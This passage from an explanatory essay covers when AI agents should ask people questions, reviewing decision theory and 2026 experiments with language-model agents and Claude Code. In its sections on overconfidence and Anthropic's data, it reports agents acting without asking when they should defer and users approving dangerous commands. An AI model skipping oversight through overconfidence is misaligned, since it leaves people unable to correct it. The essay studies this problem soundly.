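She stops once her probability has fallen to about 1.2% or risen to about 98.8%. These stopping points depend on how reliable the evidence is and on the ratio of the loss to the cost. They don't depend on her starting belief, although a scientist who starts closer to one of them usually gets there sooner. For someone who starts at 50%, evidence is worth collecting only if the loss is more than 2/(1 − 2ε) times the cost of a piece, where ε is the error rate. The loss must be more than 2.5 times the cost if the error rate is 10%, and more than ten times if it is 40%.

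Heesen found that most questions deserve little investigation. If a wrong conclusion costs no more than thirteen times as much as one piece of evidence, a scientist who starts undecided should collect at most one piece. Even if it costs a hundred times as much, she should stop by the time one answer leads the other by four pieces of evidence. These results assume that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the truth. If Rob asks Alice the same question three times, she will probably repeat any mistake she made the first time, so he needs to ask other people or find other kinds of evidence.

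### Several agents and one person

In these examples, each question has a fixed cost. When one person supervises several AI agents, the cost of one agent's question depends on what the other agents need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the information or do parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until she replies. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question.

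The model separates several costs that c and δ combine. Sending a question incurs a notification fee for the interruption, and the person's reply incurs an answer fee for her time. Each search has its own cost, and each period a task remains unfinished costs w, which depends on the task's urgency. The person is available in any period with probability a, so an agent waits 1/a periods on average if no other question is ahead of its own.

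Take an agent that has done everything else and needs only the missing information. Wang and colleagues prove that it should search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. After asking, it should go on searching whenever she is unavailable, as long as

q × (answer fee + w/a) > cost of a search,

where q is the probability that the next search succeeds. A success saves the answer fee and the rest of the wait. Each failure lowers q, because it becomes more likely that the records don't contain the information.

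In one of the paper's examples, w and the answer fee are both 1, a is 0.5, a search costs 0.1, and there is a 60% chance that the information is in the records. If it is there, each search finds it half the time. An agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed, whatever the notification fee was, because it can't get that fee back. An agent that hasn't asked yet should ask immediately if the notification fee is at most 1.5, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

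Wang and colleagues show that an agent may do better to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose w and both fees are 1, a search costs 0.1, one search is enough to show whether the information is in the records, and the person is available half the time. If the records are 50% likely to contain the information, an agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with one more period of work should ask immediately, because the person may reply while it is working, whereas a search would delay the work. This raises the probability that she has to answer a question from 0.5 to 0.75. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses her time.

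With several agents, nobody can tell which question is most urgent by looking at each task separately. In another example, task A is urgent, but a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance of settling it. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only she can settle, she should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave her free to answer C next.

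Wang and colleagues propose a policy that accounts for this congestion. For each pair of tasks, it calculates the extra cost of having them share one person instead of each having their own. Suppose only the person can settle either task, she is available half the time, and the less urgent task has a w of 1. The less urgent task then waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy adds these extra costs to the cost of each task on its own and chooses the option with the lowest estimated total.

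In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the best possible on average, and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking, and 29% less than letting each agent finish its other work, search once and then ask. It cost only 1.1% less on average than a policy that made the same calculations but ignored the prices. In a separate set of simulations, that saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

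Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on procurement tasks, with a language model doing the tasks and a script playing the manager. The language model made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the timing of searches and questions. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less than the one that ignored the prices. It searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per group of four tasks, while the other policy never searched and asked four questions. A search wasn't worth its cost to the agent that made it, but a successful one freed the manager for the other agents. The savings varied widely over the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27%, though the average was close to the 9.4% that the model's calculations predicted. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost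 the same.

These agents never face the choice that the ask-or-skip rule describes, because they can't act on a guess. Every task needs its missing information, so the only question is who supplies it and when. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest adding agents that proceed on a guess and risk having to redo the work. The researchers also assume that every reply is correct and that the policy knows how often the person is available. In simulations where the policy underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, its cost was up to 10% above the best possible.

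### A thousand years for one bit

These drawbacks of asking all matter because the opportunity is short-lived or the decision is small. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has described a case where neither is true. He was discussing assistance games, models in which an AI tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn. One objection to them is that the AI eventually stops learning and pursues a fixed goal, which may be wrong. Shah replied that a superintelligent AI with billions of years ahead of it would take great care before settling on a goal. He argued that it would be worth spending a thousand years to learn a single bit about its goal if the bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the resulting utility.

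The arithmetic is right for a future of one billion years. A thousand years is a millionth of it, so the wait leaves a fraction δ = 0.999999 of the outcome. If the answer doubles what is left with probability r, the AI can expect δ(1 + r) times what it would get by starting at once. That is an improvement when

r > (1 − δ)/δ,

which is almost exactly one in a million. With ten billion years ahead, one in ten million would be enough.

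The calculation assumes that value builds up at a steady rate, that a year in the distant future counts as much as this one, and that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Situation | Chance of doubling needed to justify a thousand-year wait |
|---|---|
| One billion years ahead, no risk, no discounting | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One million years ahead | 1 in 1,000 |
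| A 1% risk of losing everything during the wait | 1 in 99 |
| Each year counts for one part in a million less than the last | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each year counts for 0.1% less than the last | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, waiting loses 63% of the value, so even a guaranteed doubling wouldn't make up for it. The risk in the third row might come from a rival AI or a natural disaster. People alive today have their own reason to object to the wait, since they would not live to see it end. The calculation can favor waiting despite their objection only if their interests are a tiny part of the total.

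An AI might not have to stand idle for a thousand years. If it can do useful work that doesn't depend on the answer, as Wang and colleagues' agents do, it loses even less by waiting. Shah's argument also requires the AI to interpret the evidence correctly. He acknowledged that a slightly wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences might lead to a slightly wrong goal, and that this could still be catastrophic, though he wasn't sure such a mistake would be easy to make.

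Patience makes the delay from asking matter less, but it doesn't make the answer more valuable. In Shah's example, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the answer changes what the AI does and so doubles the value of the outcome. If one action is best under every hypothesis the AI considers, that chance is zero, and asking isn't worth even a second's delay.

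## Experiments with agents that calculate whether to ask

An agent that works for real users must find its own numbers to calculate what a question is worth. Rob knew how likely each value of the hotel was, but an assistant asked to "book a flight to London" isn't given any probabilities. In 2026 two groups of researchers built the calculation into assistants that run on large language models, programs that generate text and can also state probabilities when prompted. A third group used the calculation as a standard for evaluating robots that choose by their own judgement.

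### Twenty questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, supplied their agent with a list of hypotheses, the utility of each final action and a fixed cost per question. A language model estimated everything else. The agent works in rounds:

1. The model states a probability for each hypothesis, given the conversation so far. The agent finds its best guess and the expected utility of that guess.
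2. The model writes a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, the model predicts what the user would reply under each hypothesis. The agent combines these predictions with its probabilities to get the chance of each reply.
4. For each possible reply, the model states its probabilities again as if it had heard that reply. The agent averages the value of its best action over the replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
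5. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it takes its best guess.

Dong and colleagues ran this procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to identify a patient's disease from a list of 15, for a reward of 10. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing five earlier choices. In the fourth, it had to buy a product online from a request that lacked details such as size or colour.

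The experiments compared the agent that calculates whether to ask with agents that never ask, that ask a fixed number of questions, that decide for themselves when to stop, or that continue until their stated confidence reaches a threshold. The next table gives some results for GPT-4.1 on the two guessing games. The published totals match a score for ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so the highest possible score is 20.

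| Method | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if it costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 1% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask 10 questions | 10 | 10 | 60% | 78% | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Ask 20 about animals, 10 about diseases | 20 | 10 | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 8.5 | 6.5 | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
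| Calculate with a cost of 0.01 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.10 |
| Calculate with a cost of 0.05 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 74% | 78% | 13.97 | 9.07 |

The calculating agent beat the best confidence threshold at both penalties for asking. Asking 20 questions did slightly better when the penalty was lower, but much worse when it was higher.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much a mistake would lose. In a pair of games that Dong and colleagues describe, an agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the calculating agent continued to the thirteenth and changed its answer. In the animal game, the threshold agent kept asking until question 17. The calculating agent had stopped by then, because it was already 55% confident in the right animal and could win only 1.

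Dong and colleagues also varied the cost with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the calculating agent with the rival that performed best at each cost.

| Cost per question | Calculating agent | Best rival | What the best rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
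| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The comparison favours the rivals, since nobody knows in advance which threshold will suit a given cost. But at a cost of 0.20, the calculating agent did worse than an agent that never asks, whereas a correct calculation should do at least as well on average. The size of the calculating agent's advantage is also uncertain. In a second set of totals in the same paper, for the same model and games, its lead at a cost of 0.05 is 0.26 instead of 1.36.

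The agent also asked too many questions when shopping. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it asked an average of 1.7 questions per purchase. The questions raised the average purchase score from 0.54 to 0.61, but the penalties averaged 0.09, so the agent would have done better to buy at once.

### A first question worth one hundredth

The animal game also shows that the agent's estimates can't have been accurate, although it played well. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess made before any question has a 1% chance of being right. Suppose a truthful yes or no splits the animals into groups of 40 and 60. The agent then has a 1 in 40 chance of guessing right with probability 0.4 and a 1 in 60 chance with probability 0.6, which averages 2%. Any other split gives the same average, so the first question is worth 0.01. An agent with accurate probabilities that followed the five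 steps would therefore ask no questions at either cost in the GPT-4.1 table.

That would be a mistake, because seven well-chosen questions can single out one animal in 100, and at 0.05 each they add up to only 0.35. An agent that judges each question alone makes the same mistake with the two covered coins. GPT-4.1 avoided it because it overestimated the value of the first question (0.26 in the printed example). It probably did so because it generates new probabilities after each imagined reply, and nothing forces these posteriors to average out to the prior.

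Dong and colleagues checked the probabilities by comparing the models' confidence in the top hypothesis with how often it was true. The match was reasonable for animals and weaker for diseases. This check is partial because the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the other hypotheses and on how they change after a reply.

### Answering first and being corrected

In these tasks, the agent's first answer is final. But a person who gets a wrong answer from an assistant usually says so, and the assistant tries again. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts such corrections as information the agent can get by acting.

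Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a right answer is worth 1, and asking a question and getting a reply subtracts c. Asking first yields 1 − c. If the agent guesses, it is right half the time. Otherwise the user corrects it, which also subtracts c, and it then answers correctly, so the expected value of guessing is 1 − c/2. Guessing is better because the user has to explain only when the guess is wrong. If a wrong guess also does harm h, the expected value of guessing is 1 − c/2 − h/2, and the agent should ask first when h is greater than c.

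The REVOIR agent asks a question only if the value of asking, after a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of answering now and perhaps being corrected. A language model supplies the numbers for this comparison. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for its fit with the conversation, and the agent turns the scores into probabilities. The model also drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve the user under each hypothesis. It then writes five questions and simulates a reply to each one under each hypothesis. To reduce computation, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the leading hypothesis.

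A message carries no penalty up to a threshold number of words, for example 100 from the assistant or 50 from the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the threshold.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. One language model played a user with a particular meaning in mind, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with the 100-word and 50-word budgets for the methods that use them.

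| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Grade | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Let the model reason and decide | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask until the uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Maximize information gain, less cost | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
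| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and got a better grade. With larger word budgets, it also needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods in the table asked more. Its grades were close to those of the model that reasoned and decided, so it mostly saved the user time. All the differences in grade are small, and even an agent that already knew the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619.

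Comparing REVOIR with an agent that maximizes information gain tests whether reducing uncertainty also improves decisions. With the largest budget, and when the first answer was final, the information-gain agent asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The extra questions made the information-gain agent surer of the user's meaning but did not improve its answers.

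Larger models had the opposite problem. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned freely about whether to ask, it asked very few questions, and even fewer at higher reasoning effort. Its grades didn't improve consistently with effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the model uses the extra reasoning mostly to write the answer, and little of it to consider whether it has understood the request.

With a moderate amount of reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly than with any of the interactive methods. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors in four versions of the film. That answer serves the user whichever version they meant, so a clarifying question couldn't improve it much. Like the friend's house in Alice's case, listing the answers is a new option that makes a question worth less. The grading didn't penalize length, so the test doesn't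 show whether users would rather read a list than answer a question.

REVOIR did better on a second task, in which an agent prepares meals in a simulated household while trying to respect a user's unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about half, nearly as many as an agent that always asks, with an eleventh of the questions.

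Both tests used simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read some of the conversations from the factual task and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But in the 18 cases where the simulated user rejected the answer, people would have rejected it in only 8. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated users in REVOIR's tests did, and some may accept a wrong answer without noticing.

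### A robot that has dropped something

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) calculated themselves whether a robot should ask, then checked whether the models' choices agreed. They simulated a robot arm that fails to pick up an object. In some failures the object slips from the gripper because the grip is too weak, the object is too heavy or its surface is too slippery. In others the robot can't find the object, for example because something hides it. Each cause has its own repair, and the robot can choose a repair itself or ask a person what went wrong.

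The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair costs 10 more, because the robot has to undo it and start again. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it has an expected cost of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

A question costs 3. The person names the true cause with probability 0.80, gives a vague reply with probability 0.15, and names a wrong cause with probability 0.05. After a vague reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore has an expected cost of

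3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Acting and asking have the same average loss when p, the robot's chance of being right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because its average loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because its average loss is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. These formulas assume that the robot obeys any definite reply. Even if asking added nothing to the loss, a robot that was right more than 94% of the time would do better to act, because the person's mistakes would do more damage than its own.

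Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which take both images and text, with 7 to 16 billion parameters each. Each model received eight frames from each failure. To find p, the researchers first measured each model's accuracy on 25 failures of each kind. On the slipping objects, the two models they studied most closely were right about 32% of the time. Always naming the most common cause would have been right slightly more often.

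The next table shows what an accuracy of 0.32 implies at the four question costs in the experiment.

| Cost of a question | Ask if p is below | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | Never ask | 7.8 | 12.5 |

These models should ask every time at a cost of 1 or 3 and never at 6 or 10. The accuracy estimated from a sample of 25 could easily be off by 0.15. An error that large wouldn't change the advice at 1, 3 or 10, but it could reverse it at 6.

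None of the models followed this pattern when the prompt included the costs. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked after every failure, regardless of cost. InternVL3 asked 97% of the time at the lowest question cost and 77% at the highest. Llama-3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when a question cost no more than a correct repair. Cosmos-Reason2's rate varied from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of the prompt, but barely changed with the cost.

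When questions cost 10, Qwen2.5-VL still always asked, and lost between 4.6 and 6.3 more per failure than the best fixed policy. At a cost of 1, Llama-3.2 lost up to 5.1 more by acting on diagnoses that were usually wrong. Always asking happened to be right when questions cost 3, so testing Qwen2.5-VL at that cost alone would have made its judgement look much better than it was.

The researchers also gave the models the rule itself, which was to ask whenever their chance of being right was below the threshold. That didn't help, because the rule needs an estimate of p and the models' estimates were useless. On every slipping object, Qwen2.5-VL reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100. Cosmos-Reason2 did so even when it answered that the cause could not be determined, so under the rule it would always act without asking.

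Some of the models' apparent caution came from the order of the answer options rather than the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL answered "cannot be determined" for every slipping object when that option was last on the list. When it was first, the model chose it in only 3% to 6% of cases and nearly always picked the second option.

A simple classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained on the robot's force-sensor readings identified why an object was slipping 99% of the time, while no classifier that used images got above 55%. When the models received the readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause, with accuracies between 46% and 54%. If reading the sensors costs 0.5, a model that is right 51% of the time after reading them has an expected total cost of 6.4. That is lower than the expected cost of acting or asking when questions cost 6, but higher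 than that of asking when they cost 3.

Asking a person improved the diagnosis far more than the images or the sensor readings did. After a reply, the four models with enough data chose the right cause 70% to 81% of the time. But the simulated person had named the cause in nearly the same words as the robot's list of options. The researchers then replaced these replies with remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Two models stayed fairly accurate, but Cosmos3-Nano misunderstood many of the remarks, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 48%. At that accuracy, asking a question that costs 3 leads to a total cost of 9.2, compared with 7 to 8 for a robot that acts on its own diagnosis.

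### Where the probabilities come from

The studies seem to disagree about whether an agent can supply its own probabilities, but much of the difference comes from their tasks. Dong and colleagues gave the model a short list of animals or diseases and let it reason in text, and REVOIR used meanings that the model had proposed itself. Pathak and Krishna used small models, which had to interpret pictures that often didn't show the cause.

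The calculation can also work despite some kinds of error. If an agent is always overconfident to the same degree, it stops too early in every case, but a designer who notices can correct for that. Probabilities that don't vary with the evidence are worse, because no adjustment can tell the agent which cases to ask about. Pathak and Krishna measured how much a model could save by asking only when its confidence was low, as a share of what it would save by asking exactly when it was wrong. The share was zero for Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Llama-3.2. It was 56% for Pixtral when the researchers used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer instead of the confidence it stated.

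Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring a robot's accuracy before deployment, by staging failures of each kind, and using that figure to decide whether it should ask. In their tests, this measured average worked better than the models' own judgement, but it doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, and it becomes outdated when the model or its surroundings change.

### What deployed agents ask, and what people answer

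Evidence from agents in everyday use comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code asks questions when the model decides to, without calculating the value of information. In its original default setting, it also asks for permission before it acts.

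Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared tasks by complexity across 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval. Asking more on harder tasks fits the theory if those tasks leave more doubt about the right action. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. The rate of asking isn't enough to tell, because we would also need to know what Claude would have done without asking and what the user would have lost.

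Requests for permission are easier to assess, because the right response to a dangerous command is to refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

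The formula p × L gives the value of such answers. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and would lose 1,000 units, so running every command loses 1 unit per command on average. A person who refuses 17% of dangerous commands saves 0.17 units per request, and a person who refuses 5% saves 0.05. If the effort of reading a request outweighs that saving, the agent should stop asking. The ask-or-skip rule treats the burden of a request as fixed, but here each request also makes later answers less reliable. The burden of a routine question therefore includes the dangerous command that a tired user approves an hour later.

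Anthropic has responded with an automated check that reviews each command. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. In August 2026 the company made it the default for most individual and small-team plans. Anthropic reported these figures about its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. Such errors can make deferring worse than acting.

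People answer more carefully when a question covers more actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Approving a plan settles many actions at once, as one answer about a filing convention did, so a plan deserves more of the user's attention.

With experience, users also move from approving Claude's actions in advance to correcting them afterwards. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns in which they interrupt Claude rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, although the users who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early.

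By REVOIR's reasoning, this is a worthwhile trade-off as long as a wrong action does little harm before someone corrects it. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, Claude itself judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this helps only if users read such requests more closely than the testers did.

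## Why a calculated value of zero can be mistaken

An agent calculates the value of a question from its own probabilities, and someone who knows more may value the same question very differently. For example, an action might gain 10 units of utility if it is good and lose 500 if it is bad. An agent that thinks the action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad calculates that a correct answer is worth 0.05. If asking lowers utility by 1, the agent acts without asking. An observer who has seen one in a hundred such actions go wrong would value the answer at 5. By the observer's estimate, the agent loses 4 on average by not asking.

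However, making Rob ask wouldn't help if he calculates a value of exactly zero because he would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Even if the observer is right that the booking is risky, the observer would first have to change Rob's probabilities or make Alice's answer binding.

### Hypotheses missing from the list

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a factor that depends on the answer, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose Rob thinks a hotel is worth between 0 and 100 to Alice, but she uses a wheelchair and the hotel has no lift, so it is worth −200. He asks whether to book it, and she says no. If Rob believes that her answers are always right, he gave this answer a probability of zero, so he can't use Bayes' rule to update on it. If he thinks she sometimes errs, he will conclude that she made a mistake, even if she refuses a hundred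 times, because booking is good under every hypothesis he has.

Even a tiny prior probability would make a difference. Suppose Rob thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the hotel is bad for Alice, and he asks several of her friends, who are each right nine times in ten and err independently. Each "no" multiplies the odds that the hotel is bad by nine, so after seven "no" answers the probability is above 80%.

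The missing hypothesis can be about the world rather than preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know a person's utility function exactly but lack a fact that she knows, and so could choose something she can see would be disastrous. If Rob is sure that Alice loves the hotel but hasn't considered that her meeting may have moved to another city, he will see no point in checking with her.

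Assistants built on language models face the same problem. REVOIR, for instance, calculates the value of a question from five possible meanings of the user's request. If the user means something else, the reply may reveal it, and the model could then add it to the list. But the agent decides whether to ask before it gets the reply, and its calculation doesn't include the value of discovering a sixth meaning.

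One remedy is to set aside some probability for possibilities the agent hasn't thought of. Rob might assume a 1% chance that the booking is bad for an unknown reason, with an average loss of 200, and expect Alice to notice the problem. Asking her is then worth 2 instead of 0. But Rob has little basis for either number. The best available guide is probably how often similar plans have failed for reasons that nobody had listed, and a new kind of plan has no such record. The remedy also works only if Rob expects Alice to see what he has missed.

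### Overconfidence

An agent may list the right hypotheses and still be too sure of its best guess. A question whose answer is always right is worth p × L, so an agent that underestimates p by a factor of a hundred underestimates the value of asking by the same factor.

With a bell curve, a smaller error can have a large effect. Suppose an agent's estimate of U has a mean of 1, and the evidence justifies a standard deviation of 1. The next table shows what the agent calculates if it uses a different standard deviation.

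| Standard deviation the agent uses | Value of asking it calculates | Value of asking on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.083 |

An agent that estimates its uncertainty at half the correct level undervalues the question by a factor of about twenty, while one that estimates it at twice the correct level overvalues the question by a factor of almost five.

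Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Exaggerating their robot's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They infer that human oversight will probably be harder to maintain as AI systems' decisions become more complex.

A designer who doesn't know which way the robot's estimates are wrong still has some reason to prefer too many questions to too few. A needless question wastes at most the effort and delay of asking, while wrongly skipping a question can lose L. But this argument covers only whether to ask, and an underconfident robot may also propose the wrong action.

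The usual answer to overconfidence is for the agent to check its confidence against its record. This works well for moderate claims. If one guess in a hundred were wrong, the agent would get 300 in a row right only about 5% of the time, so 300 checked guesses without an error are fairly good evidence of a lower error rate. Supporting a claim of one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked guesses without an error. The guesses must also resemble the case at hand, since a perfect record of booking hotels is little evidence that an agent can safely reorganize someone's finances.

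*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help before anyone requests it, describes a problem called selective feedback. Such a system gets feedback when the user rejects a poor suggestion, but if it stays silent, it gets none about whether the user needed help. Similarly, an agent that acts without asking may get no sign that the person would have refused. A designer could have the agent ask about a random 1% of its actions, including those where it calculates that asking is worth almost nothing. Over 30,000 actions, this provides about 300 checks. Each answer may be worthless for the action it concerns, but together the answers show how far to trust the agent's probabilities in later decisions.

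### Agents that refuse free information

The calculation also assumes that the agent will respond to the answer as Good's theorem requires. An agent that doesn't may find that free information has a negative value. The following example adapts one from Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*

Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each, and 12 of the 20 marbles are black. A marble is drawn from one of the urns, chosen by a fair coin toss. An agent can bet on black, which gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0. Before deciding, it can find out which urn was chosen, at no cost. The next table shows the value that each of four agents puts on each option. The agent that uses a set of probabilities doesn't know how the black marbles are divided between the urns, while the others know that X has eight and Y has four.

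| Agent | Decide without learning the urn | Learn the urn first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gives extra weight to bad outcomes | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Uses a set of probabilities and judges by the worst | 1.4 | 0 |
| Maximizes expected utility but doubts its own updating | 1.4 | 1.37 |

The agent that maximizes expected utility would take the bet with either urn, since the bet's expected utility is 2.2 with urn X and 0.6 with urn Y. Learning which urn it has is therefore worth nothing to that agent, as the earlier condition implies. The other three agents would do better not to learn which urn they have.

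The agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes follows a rule proposed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. As Easwaran (2026) describes it in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better. The weight is R of the chance of doing at least that well, minus R of the chance of doing better, where R is a function. If R(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. The table uses R(p) = p², so black has a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.6, white has a weight of 0.64, and the bet is worth 3 × 0.36 − 0.64 = 0.44.

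If this agent learns that the urn is Y, it will decline the bet, which is then worth −0.36 to it. If it learns that the urn is X, it will bet. Learning the urn therefore gives it a gain of 3 with probability 0.4, nothing with probability 0.5, and a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. The agent weights these outcomes by 0.16, 0.65 and 0.19, so this course is worth only 0.29 to it. Neth explains that such agents are especially sensitive to the risk of misleading evidence. Here, one time in five, the coin picks urn Y and the marble is still black, so the agent misses a winning bet.

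The agent's preferences reverse if it learns that the urn is Y. Before it knows which urn it has, it would rather bet on both urns than bet on X and decline on Y, but once it knows that the urn is Y, it would rather decline than bet. An agent that obeys the independence axiom of expected utility theory can't have these preferences. Bradley and Steele, following earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld, show that an agent whose preferences reverse in this way will pay to avoid information if it foresees its later choices.

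Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against Buchak's rule. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only agents who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies that their arguments fail. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if her kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable for someone who cares only about forming good beliefs.

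Attitudes to risk can also make a question worth more than the standard calculation implies. Suppose there are ten black marbles, seven in urn X and three in urn Y. An agent that maximizes expected utility bets whichever urn it is, so learning the urn has no value. For the agent that uses R(p) = p², betting without knowing the urn is worth 0, while learning the urn before deciding is worth 0.09. An AI that maximizes expected utility on behalf of a cautious person might therefore skip a question that the person would want it to ask.

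The third agent in the table doesn't know how the 12 black marbles are divided, and it considers every possible division without assigning probabilities to them. Before it learns which urn was picked, the chance of black is exactly 0.6 under every division, so the bet is worth 1.4. Once it knows the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0.2 to 1, because either urn could hold as few as two black marbles. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility, so it now rates the bet at −0.2 and declines. It knows in advance that it will decline whichever urn the coin picked, so it would pay up to 1.4 not to find out. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss similar cases in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern argue in "When Ignorance Is Bliss" (2004) that someone with this kind of uncertainty is sometimes better off ignoring information,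 even when it is relevant to the prediction.

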